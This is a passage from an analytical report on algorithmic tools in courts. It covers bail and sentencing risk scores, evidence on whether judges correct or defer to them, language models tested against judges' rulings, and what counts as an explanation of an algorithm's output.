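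Disagreement between judges doesn't prove error, because a strict judge and a lenient one may estimate the same risk and differ over whether it justifies jail. But a defendant has a fair complaint if his liberty depends on which of them he gets. A points table would remove that complaint because it gives the same answer to the same inputs, but it would also repeat its mistakes in every courtroom that used it.

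### The New York bail cases

Showing that an algorithm would make fewer mistakes is harder, because researchers can see whether released defendants return to court but not whether jailed ones would have. They could assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and record, but a judge may have jailed someone for a reason that isn't in the data, such as his telling her he was leaving town. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

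The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) avoided much of this problem by using data from New York City, where chance largely determined which judge heard a case and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose that, from similar groups of 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90 and a stricter one releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, treat the ten the algorithm ranks as riskiest as if they had been jailed, and count the missed court dates among the other 80. Those outcomes are known because the lenient judge released all 80. The researchers can then compare the count with that for the stricter judge's 80. They found that stricter judges could have prevented as much crime while jailing fewer than half as many additional people.

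To estimate what would happen if the algorithm ranked every defendant, they also needed outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judges had jailed. Those outcomes don't exist, so they ran the simulation under a range of assumptions. The algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with the same amount of crime. Even if every jailed defendant would have offended, the reductions would have been 14.4 and 18.5 per cent respectively. Racial disparities could have fallen at the same time.

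"Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, so the 24.7 per cent figure is weak evidence about burglary or violence. However, this measure suited the law. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US Justice Department digest of the study, the risk of failure to appear was the only legal basis for these decisions in the city's non-felony cases. In those cases, the algorithm therefore did not ignore any legitimate reason judges had for jailing people.

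The study also shows where the judges went wrong. They released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A second model, which the researchers trained only to imitate the judges, did better than the judges. It had learned their usual habits without their day-to-day lapses, which suggests that much of the variation in their decisions was noise.

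Still, some judges may have predicted well but cared about other things. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, reanalysed the same cases to test this. According to UChicago Crime Lab (2024), he models a judge who predicts accurately from the recorded facts and some private information, then decides according to her own preferences. If no such preferences could explain a real judge's decisions, that judge must be making systematic prediction mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his 2024 estimate that at least 20 per cent of the judges make such mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, covered in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, put the figure at 32 per cent or more, so the estimate seems to depend quite heavily on details of the method.

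This doesn't show that the other 80 per cent were free of error, because the test catches only mistakes that no set of preferences could explain. More usefully, Rambachan found that letting an algorithm replace judges only where they erred systematically gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. When the algorithm replaced them everywhere, the result depended on the relative weight given to jailing people unnecessarily and to missed court dates. If he is right, giving humans the final say leads to worse decisions in some identifiable cases, but the New York data don't justify abolishing it in every case.

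### The tools that courts actually use

Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York's judges with an algorithm they had built themselves, not a tool in use at the time. The algorithm combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors in the ones before it. By contrast, most courts that use risk scores have a points table or something like it.

Researchers usually rate risk assessment tools by their AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend or miss court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. One review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. At 0.7, a tool ranks three out of ten such pairs the wrong way round. For sentencing tools, studies with more than 500 people found values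 between 0.57 and 0.75. These values are better than chance, but a judge would be wrong to treat the score as a measurement, like a blood test. Few studies check whether people with a predicted risk of 10 per cent reoffend about 10 per cent of the time.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who decided without the PSA did better than its recommendations in a comparison by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025). The PSA was wrong about more people's reoffending and raised more false alarms, so following it would have meant demanding cash bail more often than necessary. This doesn't contradict the New York study, which tested a different algorithm in a different court and mainly counted missed court dates. But a government that cites the New York study to justify buying a points table is relying on evidence about a different product. More advanced software may not help much, since simulations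 disagree on whether machine learning beats older methods when given only a few facts, such as age and criminal record.

An older dispute concerned whether COMPAS could predict reoffending better than untrained people. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes how Dressel and Farid (2018) showed 400 online volunteers short descriptions of 50 real defendants each. The volunteers' predictions were correct 62 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS. However, the volunteers learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges never do. In later experiments without this feedback, people did considerably worse. The results reveal little about whether judges would do better or worse than COMPAS, because none of these volunteers had to read a police report or listen to a lawyer.

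### What counts as a mistake

The bail judge's "high risk" label reflects someone's decision about how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed court date. Researchers face the same choice when they compare the judge with an algorithm. Fairness between groups requires a further choice, as a hypothetical tool applied to two groups of 100 defendants shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
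| Marked "high risk" | 50 | 20 |
| Miss court despite a "high risk" label being attached | 20 | 8 |
| Marked "moderate" | 50 | 80 |
| Miss court after a "moderate" label | 5 | 8 |
| Return to court | 75 | 84 |
| Return to court, but marked "high risk" | 30 | 12 |

A judge who jails everyone marked "high risk" in group A prevents 20 missed court dates but also jails 30 people who would have returned to court. Raising the threshold for "high risk" would free some of those 30, along with some of the 20 who would miss court.

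In both groups, 40 per cent of people marked "high risk" miss court, as do 10 per cent of those marked "moderate", so the tool is fair in the sense that each label means the same thing for both groups. But among people who would have returned, it marks 40 per cent of group A (30 of 75) as "high risk" and only 14 per cent of group B (12 of 84). A defendant in group A who would have returned could reasonably call that unfair.

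Better programming can't remove this conflict, because it follows from the arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that misses court, *v* the share of "high risk" labels that prove correct, and *t* the share of those who miss court whom the tool had marked. The share of returning defendants with a "high risk" label is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

For group A, this gives 1/3 × 1.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If two groups have the same *v* and *t* but different values of *p*, their false-alarm rates must differ, unless the tool raises no false alarms. A court could bring the rates closer by setting a separate threshold for each group, but the meaning of "high risk" would then depend on the defendant's group.

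The choice of measure affects published findings. A review of 11 studies found that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, although three of the studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. The studies mostly tested whether the labels meant the same for each group, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that comparing false-alarm rates might have produced a different result. This doesn't favour judges, though, because the same formula applies to a judge who sorts defendants in her head. With an algorithm, people can at least calculate the rates beforehand and argue about them.

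The value of *p* is also uncertain when the outcome is a new arrest. If police patrol group A's neighbourhood more heavily, its members will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. A tool trained on those arrests will rate them as riskier, and it will look accurate when researchers test it against more arrests. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* describes a model trained on convictions instead, because a conviction requires much stronger evidence. This removes many wrongful arrests from the data, but it still misses undetected crimes, and a conviction still usually begins with police looking in a particular place. Missed court dates are easier to record reliably, but the man who spent the day in hospital is counted the same as someone who fled abroad.

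### Language models on judges' cases

Researchers can check whether a defendant released on bail returned to court, but no later event shows whether a legal ruling was correct. They therefore give language models cases that judges have already decided and compare the models' answers with the judges'.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) took an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges and repeated it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The case was a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes trial. Its versions varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, while precedent influenced GPT-4o and the law students who took part in the original experiment. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model into behaving more like the judges and failed. They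 concluded that it was a formalist, meaning that it followed the legal rules regardless of who benefited.

Their next paper used the everyday question of which state's law applies to a road accident. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* ("AI as a judge"), a Czech report on the paper, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges did so in 52 per cent of cases. The slightly older GPT-4.1 was correct in 50 per cent.

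Posner and Saran suggest that because some legal doctrines are flexible standards, a judge may use them to avoid a result that seems morally wrong. They don't accuse the judges of carelessness. Their explanation is possible, but the judges in the road-accident experiment did not favour the more sympathetic party, so sympathy can't explain why they missed the correct answer so often. Some of their wrong answers were plain errors. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's April 2026 lecture, notes that the judges were inconsistent and occasionally got facts or law wrong.

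More recent models have also done well on criminal cases. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 128 real cases, with statutes, precedents and evidence that included recordings. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment, a rigid one that ignored the circumstances, and one that relied on unsupported grounds. GPT-5.6's outcome was closer to the court's than to either alternative in 93.75 per cent of cases. The figure for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that anyone can download, was 54.69 per cent. In the remaining cases, the commercial models' outcomes tended to be closer to the rigid judgment, and the open-weight models' outcomes to the one based on unsupported grounds.

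This test can't show that a model is better than a judge, because it treats the court's decision as the right answer. GPT-5.6 also matched the exact sentence in 85 per cent of cases, which is suspiciously high given how much judges differ from one another. The researchers hid the outcomes, changed the names and blocked online searches. But the cases were over and their recordings were public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

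Agreement between models is not necessarily a good sign. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares people's and models' answers to questions about what is reasonable, a word used in law in place of a fixed number. People's answers varied widely, while the models' answers clustered tightly. When asked how much notice a landlord should give, most models answered 24. The typical model answer often fell within the range of human answers. But if courts relied on models, one view of reasonableness would apply to every tenancy, including those where a thoughtful judge would have chosen a different figure.

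A model that gives consistent answers to the same text may still reach a different decision when a better lawyer writes the text. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had split. They had models of varying skill argue each side and other models decide. The study found that AI judges can be "very persuadable", according to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026). Suttle and Lillis want a judge to be open to argument, but not so open that the skill of the advocates decides the case. Good lawyers presumably sway human judges too, but the finding weakens the hope that a program would give no advantage to a landlord who has a lawyer over a tenant who doesn't.

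### From a question to a judgment

In most of these tests, the model answers a question about a tidy set of facts, which language models now do well. In a blind comparison described by the University of Copenhagen (2026), 16 American law professors preferred models' answers to their colleagues' about 75 per cent of the time. The questions came from contracts courses, and the answers were short.

Writing a whole judgment is harder. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, the models that took the Polish appeal chamber's exam averaged 72 per cent for factual correctness but less than 40 per cent for legal reasoning. Those models are now old, and the gap may have narrowed. A language model's marks for the written judgments also differed substantially from the human examiners', which is a reason to distrust tests in which one model grades another.

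Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, explain why finding the facts is especially difficult. A program can look up the relevant statute, but no legal database records whether a kitchen worktop was already burnt when the tenant moved in. If the evidence is too weak to tell, a judge must still decide the case by applying the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the facts remain unclear. A model that instead picks the more likely story could order the tenant to pay even though the landlord had not proved the claim. Linna and Linna recommend starting with simple cases, and think that current techniques are still inadequate for decisions that require discretion.

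### Whether a judge should follow the rule more closely

Posner asked his audience in April whether they would want law students to be judges. The question rests on the assumption that experienced judges depart from rules for good reasons. Sometimes they do, but his experiments are weak evidence of it. Drivers and insurers need to know which state's law governs an accident, and they can't rely on a court that gets this right about half the time. The influence of sympathy in the war-crimes appeal is also worrying, because a judge who is lenient with a likeable defendant may be harsh with an unpleasant one who has the same legal argument. Mercy in sentencing is different, because judges there are often expected by law to consider the person.

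Following a rule more closely is better when the rule fits the case. A harder test is a case the rule's writers didn't foresee, and making a defendant more or less likeable doesn't create one. The criminal cases that Tu and colleagues used come closer, because the lawyers' rigid judgments show what happens if nobody considers the circumstances. GPT-5.6 was closest to the rigid judgment in only seven of the 128 cases, so the description of AI as a formalist judge may already be out of date. A points table, however, is as rigid as before. It would give the man from the bail hearing two points for the day he spent in hospital, and a judge who followed it more closely would repeat that mistake more consistently.

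## Whether judges correct the tools they use

The man at the bail hearing needs a judge who notices that his score includes two points for a day in hospital and departs from the rating. A rule that gives judges the last word protects people like him only if judges catch such errors without adding too many of their own. Judges often depart from risk scores, but it is much less clear that they do so in the right cases.

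### A trial in Wisconsin

The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers tested the PSA, the American pretrial points table, in real bail hearings. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) call this, to their knowledge, the first randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. At a first hearing, a judge either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. The PSA scores the person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula combines these scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. In each case, chance determined whether the judge saw the scores and recommendation.

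Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of the cases. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation 69.9 per cent of the time when the judge could not see it, and 75.5 per cent when the judge could. Most of the agreement therefore did not depend on seeing the recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time, but Ben-Michael and colleagues' table gives that figure for cases where the judge did not see it.

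The counts in the same table show who had to pay:

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Some decisions shifted to match the recommendation, both towards cash bail and away from it, but the overall share of people who had to pay barely changed. When shown a recommendation of cash bail, the judge rejected it almost half the time.

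Ben-Michael and colleagues then tested whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the PSA. A mistake means demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or offended. Researchers can't observe the first kind directly, but a randomised trial lets them compare how often it happens with and without the PSA. Suppose each half of the trial has 100 people, 80 of whom would behave well on a signature bond. The researchers don't know the number is 80, but they know random assignment makes it roughly equal in the two halves. If 60 people in one half get a signature bond and behave well, and 65 do in the other, then about five fewer people in the second half must have faced a needless demand for cash.

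They found no significant difference in mistakes, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Seeing the recommendation didn't make the judge noticeably better at departing from it in the right cases either.

The PSA on its own was harsher than the judge, especially towards non-white arrestees, so the judge protected people by departing from it. But the judge was just as lenient without seeing the PSA, which suggests that this protection came from the judge's ordinary assessment of each case, not from skill at spotting the tool's errors.

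These are interim results from about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. They also refer to "the same human judge" in both groups, so the findings may reflect the habits of very few people. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) includes a mathematical model in which a judge responds more to recommendations when she sees them in more of her cases. If real judges behave like that, a trial that shows the tool in half of all cases will underestimate its influence in a court that shows it in every case.

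### Young offenders in Virginia

Virginia's courts have used risk scores in sentencing since the early 2000s. For a nonviolent offender, a low enough score produces a recommendation against jail or prison, which the judge may ignore. *Judging Risk*, a study of how Virginia's judges use the scores, points out that American states have generally made these tools advisory, so their effect depends largely on how judges use them.

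Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff for a lenient recommendation. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation itself must therefore have influenced the judges. Still, fewer than half of the people with a lenient recommendation avoided jail or prison.

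Overall, judges locked up as many nonviolent offenders as before. They gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges identify the riskiest people. Judges also appeared to use the scores less as the years passed.

Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they regard young offenders as less to blame. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones, and their sentences rose by 12 per cent. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 per cent. In the published version of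 the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young.

Many of these overrides were mistakes by the tool's standard, because the young people were in fact likely to reoffend. But the judges may have predicted that and still thought a 20-year-old deserved another chance.

Other overrides are much harder to defend. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high score. A court that only counted overrides could not distinguish this unequal treatment from leniency towards young defendants.

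### The judges whose overrides help

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in an American city and compared their overrides with what the algorithm would have done. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The other 10 per cent did better in both accuracy and fairness. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges, so the successful group is about six people.

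Angelova and colleagues found some evidence that those six made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add details from the case reports that the researchers collected. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although such an address hardly predicts whether someone will misbehave before trial.

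The judge in the burglary case would have to make the same kind of distinction. The defendant's hospital stay, if he can prove it, removes the reason for two of his points. His move to his sister's home might make no difference, but a judge could easily give it too much weight.

### When an override improves on the tool

The arithmetic of overrides is simplest for a prediction with two possible answers, such as whether someone will return to court. Overriding the tool then means choosing the other answer. This corrects the decision if the tool was wrong and spoils it if the tool was right. Let *r* be the share of all cases in which the judge overrides the tool, and *q* the share of those overrides that are right. Overrides then correct *rq* of all decisions and spoil *r*(1 − *q*), so accuracy changes by

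*rq* − *r*(1 − *q*) = *r*(2*q* − 1).

Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. If a judge overrides the tool in 30 cases out of 100 and is right in 12 of them, the judge corrects 12 errors and creates 18. With *r* = 0.30 and *q* = 0.40, the formula gives −0.06, so accuracy falls by 6 percentage points.

This is a demanding standard when the tool is fairly good. If the tool is right 70 per cent of the time, a judge who overrides it at random will be right in only 30 per cent of her overrides, and 30 such overrides in 100 cases would lower accuracy by 12 percentage points. The judge whose overrides are right 40 per cent of the time has noticed something real about her cases, but she still makes the results worse. If the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, random overrides are right only 10 per cent of the time, so hers must be right more than five times as often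 to improve the results.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose all 30 overrides release people whom the tool would have jailed, so that 12 people avoid a needless stay in jail and 18 miss court. If one needless jailing is as bad as two missed court dates, the overrides do more good than harm, even though accuracy falls.

Ben-Michael and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Wisconsin. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable to the PSA if a needless demand for cash counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. The same was true for new violent crime at a weight of 0.35 or more. The PSA was not clearly preferable at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100. The figure for violent crime is less impressive than it looks because only about 5 per cent of the cases led to a new violent offence. A lenient judge will therefore be right about most people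 without any particular insight into them.

The formula leaves out aims other than prediction, so it would count leniency towards a young Virginian as an error if he later reoffended. It also compares the judge only with the tool. Neither *r* nor *q* captures cases where a judge would have decided correctly without the tool but followed it into an error, because she didn't override anything. Automation bias consists of these cases. To find them, researchers need to know what the judge would have decided without the tool.

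### Whether judges rely on tools too much

Ben Green, an American scholar who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that people generally can't supervise algorithms the way oversight rules expect. He thinks the rules can do harm by making it acceptable to adopt inadequate tools, since a person is supposed to catch the errors, and by leaving that person to take the blame for the errors she misses.

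Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the available studies that judges rely too much on risk scores or use them as a shortcut. Judges often override the scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over time, though automation bias might have been expected to increase it. They think these findings should calm fears about automation bias, but they also want more studies that follow judges over longer periods.

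The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi show that judges don't simply obey the tools, whereas Green doubts that judges can find the tools' errors. The overrides that Angelova and colleagues studied mostly looked random, and a judge who ignores a tool at random is neither relying on it too much nor supervising it. Green's claim that oversight rules encourage governments to buy bad tools is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it, and doing so would take a different kind of evidence.

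There is also some evidence that recommendations steer judges more than the Wisconsin trial suggests. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, compares bail cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article on bail decisions, notes that adding recommendations changed what judges did even when the predictions stayed the same and so gave them no new information about the defendant's risk.

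Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac something similar. If a judge releases someone who reoffends, she may face a public outcry, but hardly anyone notices if she jails someone who would not have reoffended. She can point to a low risk score to defend a release. This could help if fear of an outcry makes judges too harsh, but it also means that judges may follow a tool because it protects them, whether or not they think it is right.

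Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, report that the officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although 18 per cent of the people it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. These officials aren't judges, but it is hard to believe that people who checked such a system carefully would disagree with it so rarely. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi drew overwhelmingly on American studies, so their reassuring findings may not apply in places where officials so rarely disagree with the system.

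### Why a draft is harder to correct than a score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review also excludes tools that write documents, so its findings apply to the bail judge but not to the small-claims judge, whose position is worse in several ways.

The bail judge can reject a label quickly by ordering release, while to reject a draft the small-claims judge has to find the photograph, work out what the landlord owes and rewrite the reasons, with nineteen other files waiting. If Albright is right that judges respond to the burden of each decision, this difference alone should make them more willing to accept drafts than scores. The bail judge also sees the man and hears his lawyer, whatever the label is. The small-claims judge may know the file only through the draft and so have nothing to compare it with.

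Virginia's judges may have lost interest in the scores because the scores gave them little information. Stevenson and Doleac's own prediction model explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending. Drafts from a good language model, by contrast, will mostly be right. A judge who has found nothing wrong in forty drafts has little reason to read the forty-first closely, so judges may check less carefully as the models improve.

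The override formula can make such a judge look better than she is. Suppose that 10 drafts in 100 reach the wrong result, and that she corrects two of them and signs the rest. Then *r* is 0.02 and *q* is 1, so she has raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, but eight people still get the wrong result. For drafts, a more useful measure is the share of the tool's errors that the judge catches, which is *rq* divided by the tool's error rate, or 20 per cent in this example.

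Research on judges who work with language models has barely begun. The orders that two American federal judges withdrew in 2025 show that judges can miss even invented quotations, but not how often this happens. In the Polish exam study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, experienced examiners easily found the faults in the models' rulings. They noticed that GPT-4.1 had raised a problem that did not exist in the case, and that Claude 4 Sonnet had produced more than 3,500 words with contradictions and made-up provisions. But their job was to mark these texts, whereas a judge with many files reads a draft in order to finish a case. The examiners warned that such automation could create "a false sense of adequacy".

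*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study done with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, examines a task much closer to daily court work. A court can give a default judgment when the defendant never responds to the claim. These cases are good for studying such tools because no opponent will point out what the reviewer has missed.

### Deciding before seeing the output

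The remedy with the most experimental support is to have people form a view before they see the tool's. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to assess three criminal cases with the help of what they believed was an AI system, though the researchers had scripted its answers. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, and in the last case the system contradicted the witnesses. Half of the participants gave their judgment before seeing the system's answer, and half gave it afterwards.

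In the case where the system gave the wrong answer, 66.2 per cent of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw the system's answer before judging. The first group then saw the system's answer and could confirm or change their own. After this, only 43.2 per cent of them gave the right verdict, which was not significantly better than the 34.2 per cent in the other group. At least 17 of the 49 people who had been right must have changed their answer. Few of them adopted the system's answer outright, and many seem to have moved to the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt.

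People who judged first did worse, however, when the system was right. In those two cases, 35.1 per cent of them were correct both times, compared with 63.2 per cent of those who saw the system's answer beforehand. In a second experiment, 260 people assessed nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the system's advice indicated guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among those who had seen the advice. Both groups still leaned towards innocence, so the advice changed their estimates more than their conclusions.

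Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen, in which participants predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants who made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. The participants were all lay people who worked from short descriptions and had no backlog of cases or career to protect. Judges may hold on to a first view more firmly than they did.

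A court could try this by having the judge enter a provisional outcome and her main reason before the software opens the draft. At a bail hearing this would take perhaps a minute. The small-claims judge would first have to read the file, which would use up much of the time the draft was supposed to save. But if she entered "repay 1,800" and then signed an order for 600, anyone reviewing the case could see that the draft had changed her mind and ask why. Since people in the experiment gave up correct views so readily, the court should probably require her to explain the change before she signs.

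### Reasons, time and monitoring

If a judge has to give reasons only when she departs from the tool, agreeing with it is easier. Requiring reasons in both cases removes that imbalance, and Albright's findings suggest that small differences in burden can matter. But neither she nor the researchers in Wisconsin and Virginia tested such a rule. Judges could satisfy the rule with a stock phrase, or have a language model write the reasons. A narrower question, such as which fact outside the table the judge considered and what she made of it, would be harder to avoid. The bail judge would at least have to write something about the hospital.

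The evidence for limits on caseload is also indirect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on automation bias in which workload affected how people responded to a tool's advice, but no court study in this report tested a limit. The argument is mostly arithmetic. A judge who handles twenty files in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. If the court buys a drafting tool and assigns her thirty files because she now works faster, she has 16. A limit would let her use some of the time she saves for reading.

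Override rates are easy to monitor but make a poor target. The rate *r* gives no information about *q*, and a judge who learns that her rate is suspiciously low can raise it by overriding the tool in randomly chosen cases. Evidence on public scrutiny is also discouraging. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, bail judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their old habits soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. An extreme override rate is a good reason to review a judge's cases, but it doesn't show what she is doing wrong.

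For risk scores, a court could track the people a judge released against the tool's advice and tell her how many were arrested again. Such feedback seems to have helped the volunteers in the COMPAS experiments, so it might help judges too. But the court couldn't learn whether the people she jailed against the tool's advice would have been arrested again if released.

For drafts, courts would have to create the test themselves. They could give judges files from closed cases with drafts that contain planted errors, such as a missing photograph, and count how many errors the judges find in the time they normally have. Green wants governments to show that human oversight works before they adopt a tool that depends on it. This seems especially reasonable for drafting tools, because a missed court date eventually shows up in the records, but the court would have no way to learn from later events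 that the judge in the tenant's case had missed page 41.

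## What counts as an explanation of an algorithm's output

Judges can miss a tool's errors, but the people affected may be better placed to find them. The man at the bail hearing knows that he was in hospital, and the tenant knows what her photograph shows. They can point out an error only if they know where to look. Many writers on court algorithms therefore want them to have an "explanation", a word that covers at least five different things.

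### Five things called an explanation

A court discloses its use of a tool if it tells the parties that it used one, which one, and for what task. The tenant would learn that a language model had drafted her ruling from the file. This tells her very little, but without it she has no reason to ask for more.

With access to the code or documents, a party's expert might work out how the tool operates, but how much this helps depends on why the tool is hard to understand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses "black box" both for models that are too complicated for anyone to follow and for models that a company keeps secret. She considers COMPAS secret but not too complicated, because its documentation suggests that people could follow the model if Equivant published it. Access would solve that problem.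 It would not help the tenant, because a language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody could tell from reading them how the worktop affected the output.

A general explanation describes how a system works across cases, including its inputs, weights, training and error rates. A court can give it before any hearing. According to Metikoš and Van Domselaar, ADELE, the pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, offers only this kind of explanation and cannot show how it reached a particular prediction.

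A specific explanation is an account of why the system gave this output in this case. INACIA's developers instruct the Brazilian system's language model to state specific reasons for the category it assigns to a case, but those may not be the real reasons.

Legal reasons are the facts, law and reasoning on which the court rests its judgment. Linna and Linna write that every step in them must be justifiable and open to scrutiny by the parties, higher courts and the public. A judge can give good legal reasons without understanding the tool, and even an engineer's complete description of the tool need not include any. The law grants only some of these five things, so a party who asks only for "an explanation" may receive the wrong one.

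### Why a cause is not a justification

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, mention someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. If a lender's program worked that way, the lender could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been born on 5 January. She would know exactly what caused the refusal, but no court would accept her birth date as a reason for it. Wachter and colleagues point out that such a statement describes what a belief depends on, and that the belief need not reflect reality.

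Missed court dates are a much better predictor than star signs, but knowing that two missed dates caused a "high risk" label still doesn't justify detention by itself. The judge has to establish that the record is correct and that the label means what she thinks it means. She also has to decide whether the law permits detention for a risk of that size, and whether a text message on the morning of the hearing would be enough instead. A lawyer can dispute each of these points. Knowing the cause of the label helps with the first two but hardly at all with the others.

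A justification may also omit what caused the output. The tenant's draft might cite only sound law and a real invoice, even though the model leaned towards the landlord because most of the rulings in its training data favoured landlords.

### A bail score worked through

A table smaller than the one in the burglary case makes these differences easier to see. It gives 2 points for each missed court date but counts at most two of them. It adds 1 point for a pending charge and 1 for being under 23. A total of 4 or more is "high". If *m* is the number of missed dates, *c* is 1 for someone with a pending charge and *a* is 1 for someone under 23 (otherwise both are 0), the score is

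*S* = 2 × min(*m*, 2) + *c* + *a*.

Another defendant, also 22, has two missed court dates and no pending charge. His score is 2 × 2 + 0 + 1, or 5, so his rating is "high".

The general explanation, which is the same for every defendant, is this formula, the threshold and the evidence behind them, such as how many people with each total came back to court. The specific explanation is that this defendant has 4 points for missing hearings on 3 March and 9 June, 1 point for his age and none for a pending charge.

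A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. They look for the smallest change that produces a different result while everything else stays the same, but think several different counterfactuals may often be more useful than one. Anyone who can run the program again with different inputs can produce such an explanation without understanding how the program works.

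| Inputs | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22, two missed dates | 5 | High |
| Aged 22, one missed date | 3 | Not high |
| Aged 30, two missed dates | 4 | High |
| Aged 30, one missed date | 2 | Not high |

With one missed date he would no longer be "high". At 30 he would have a lower score but the same label.

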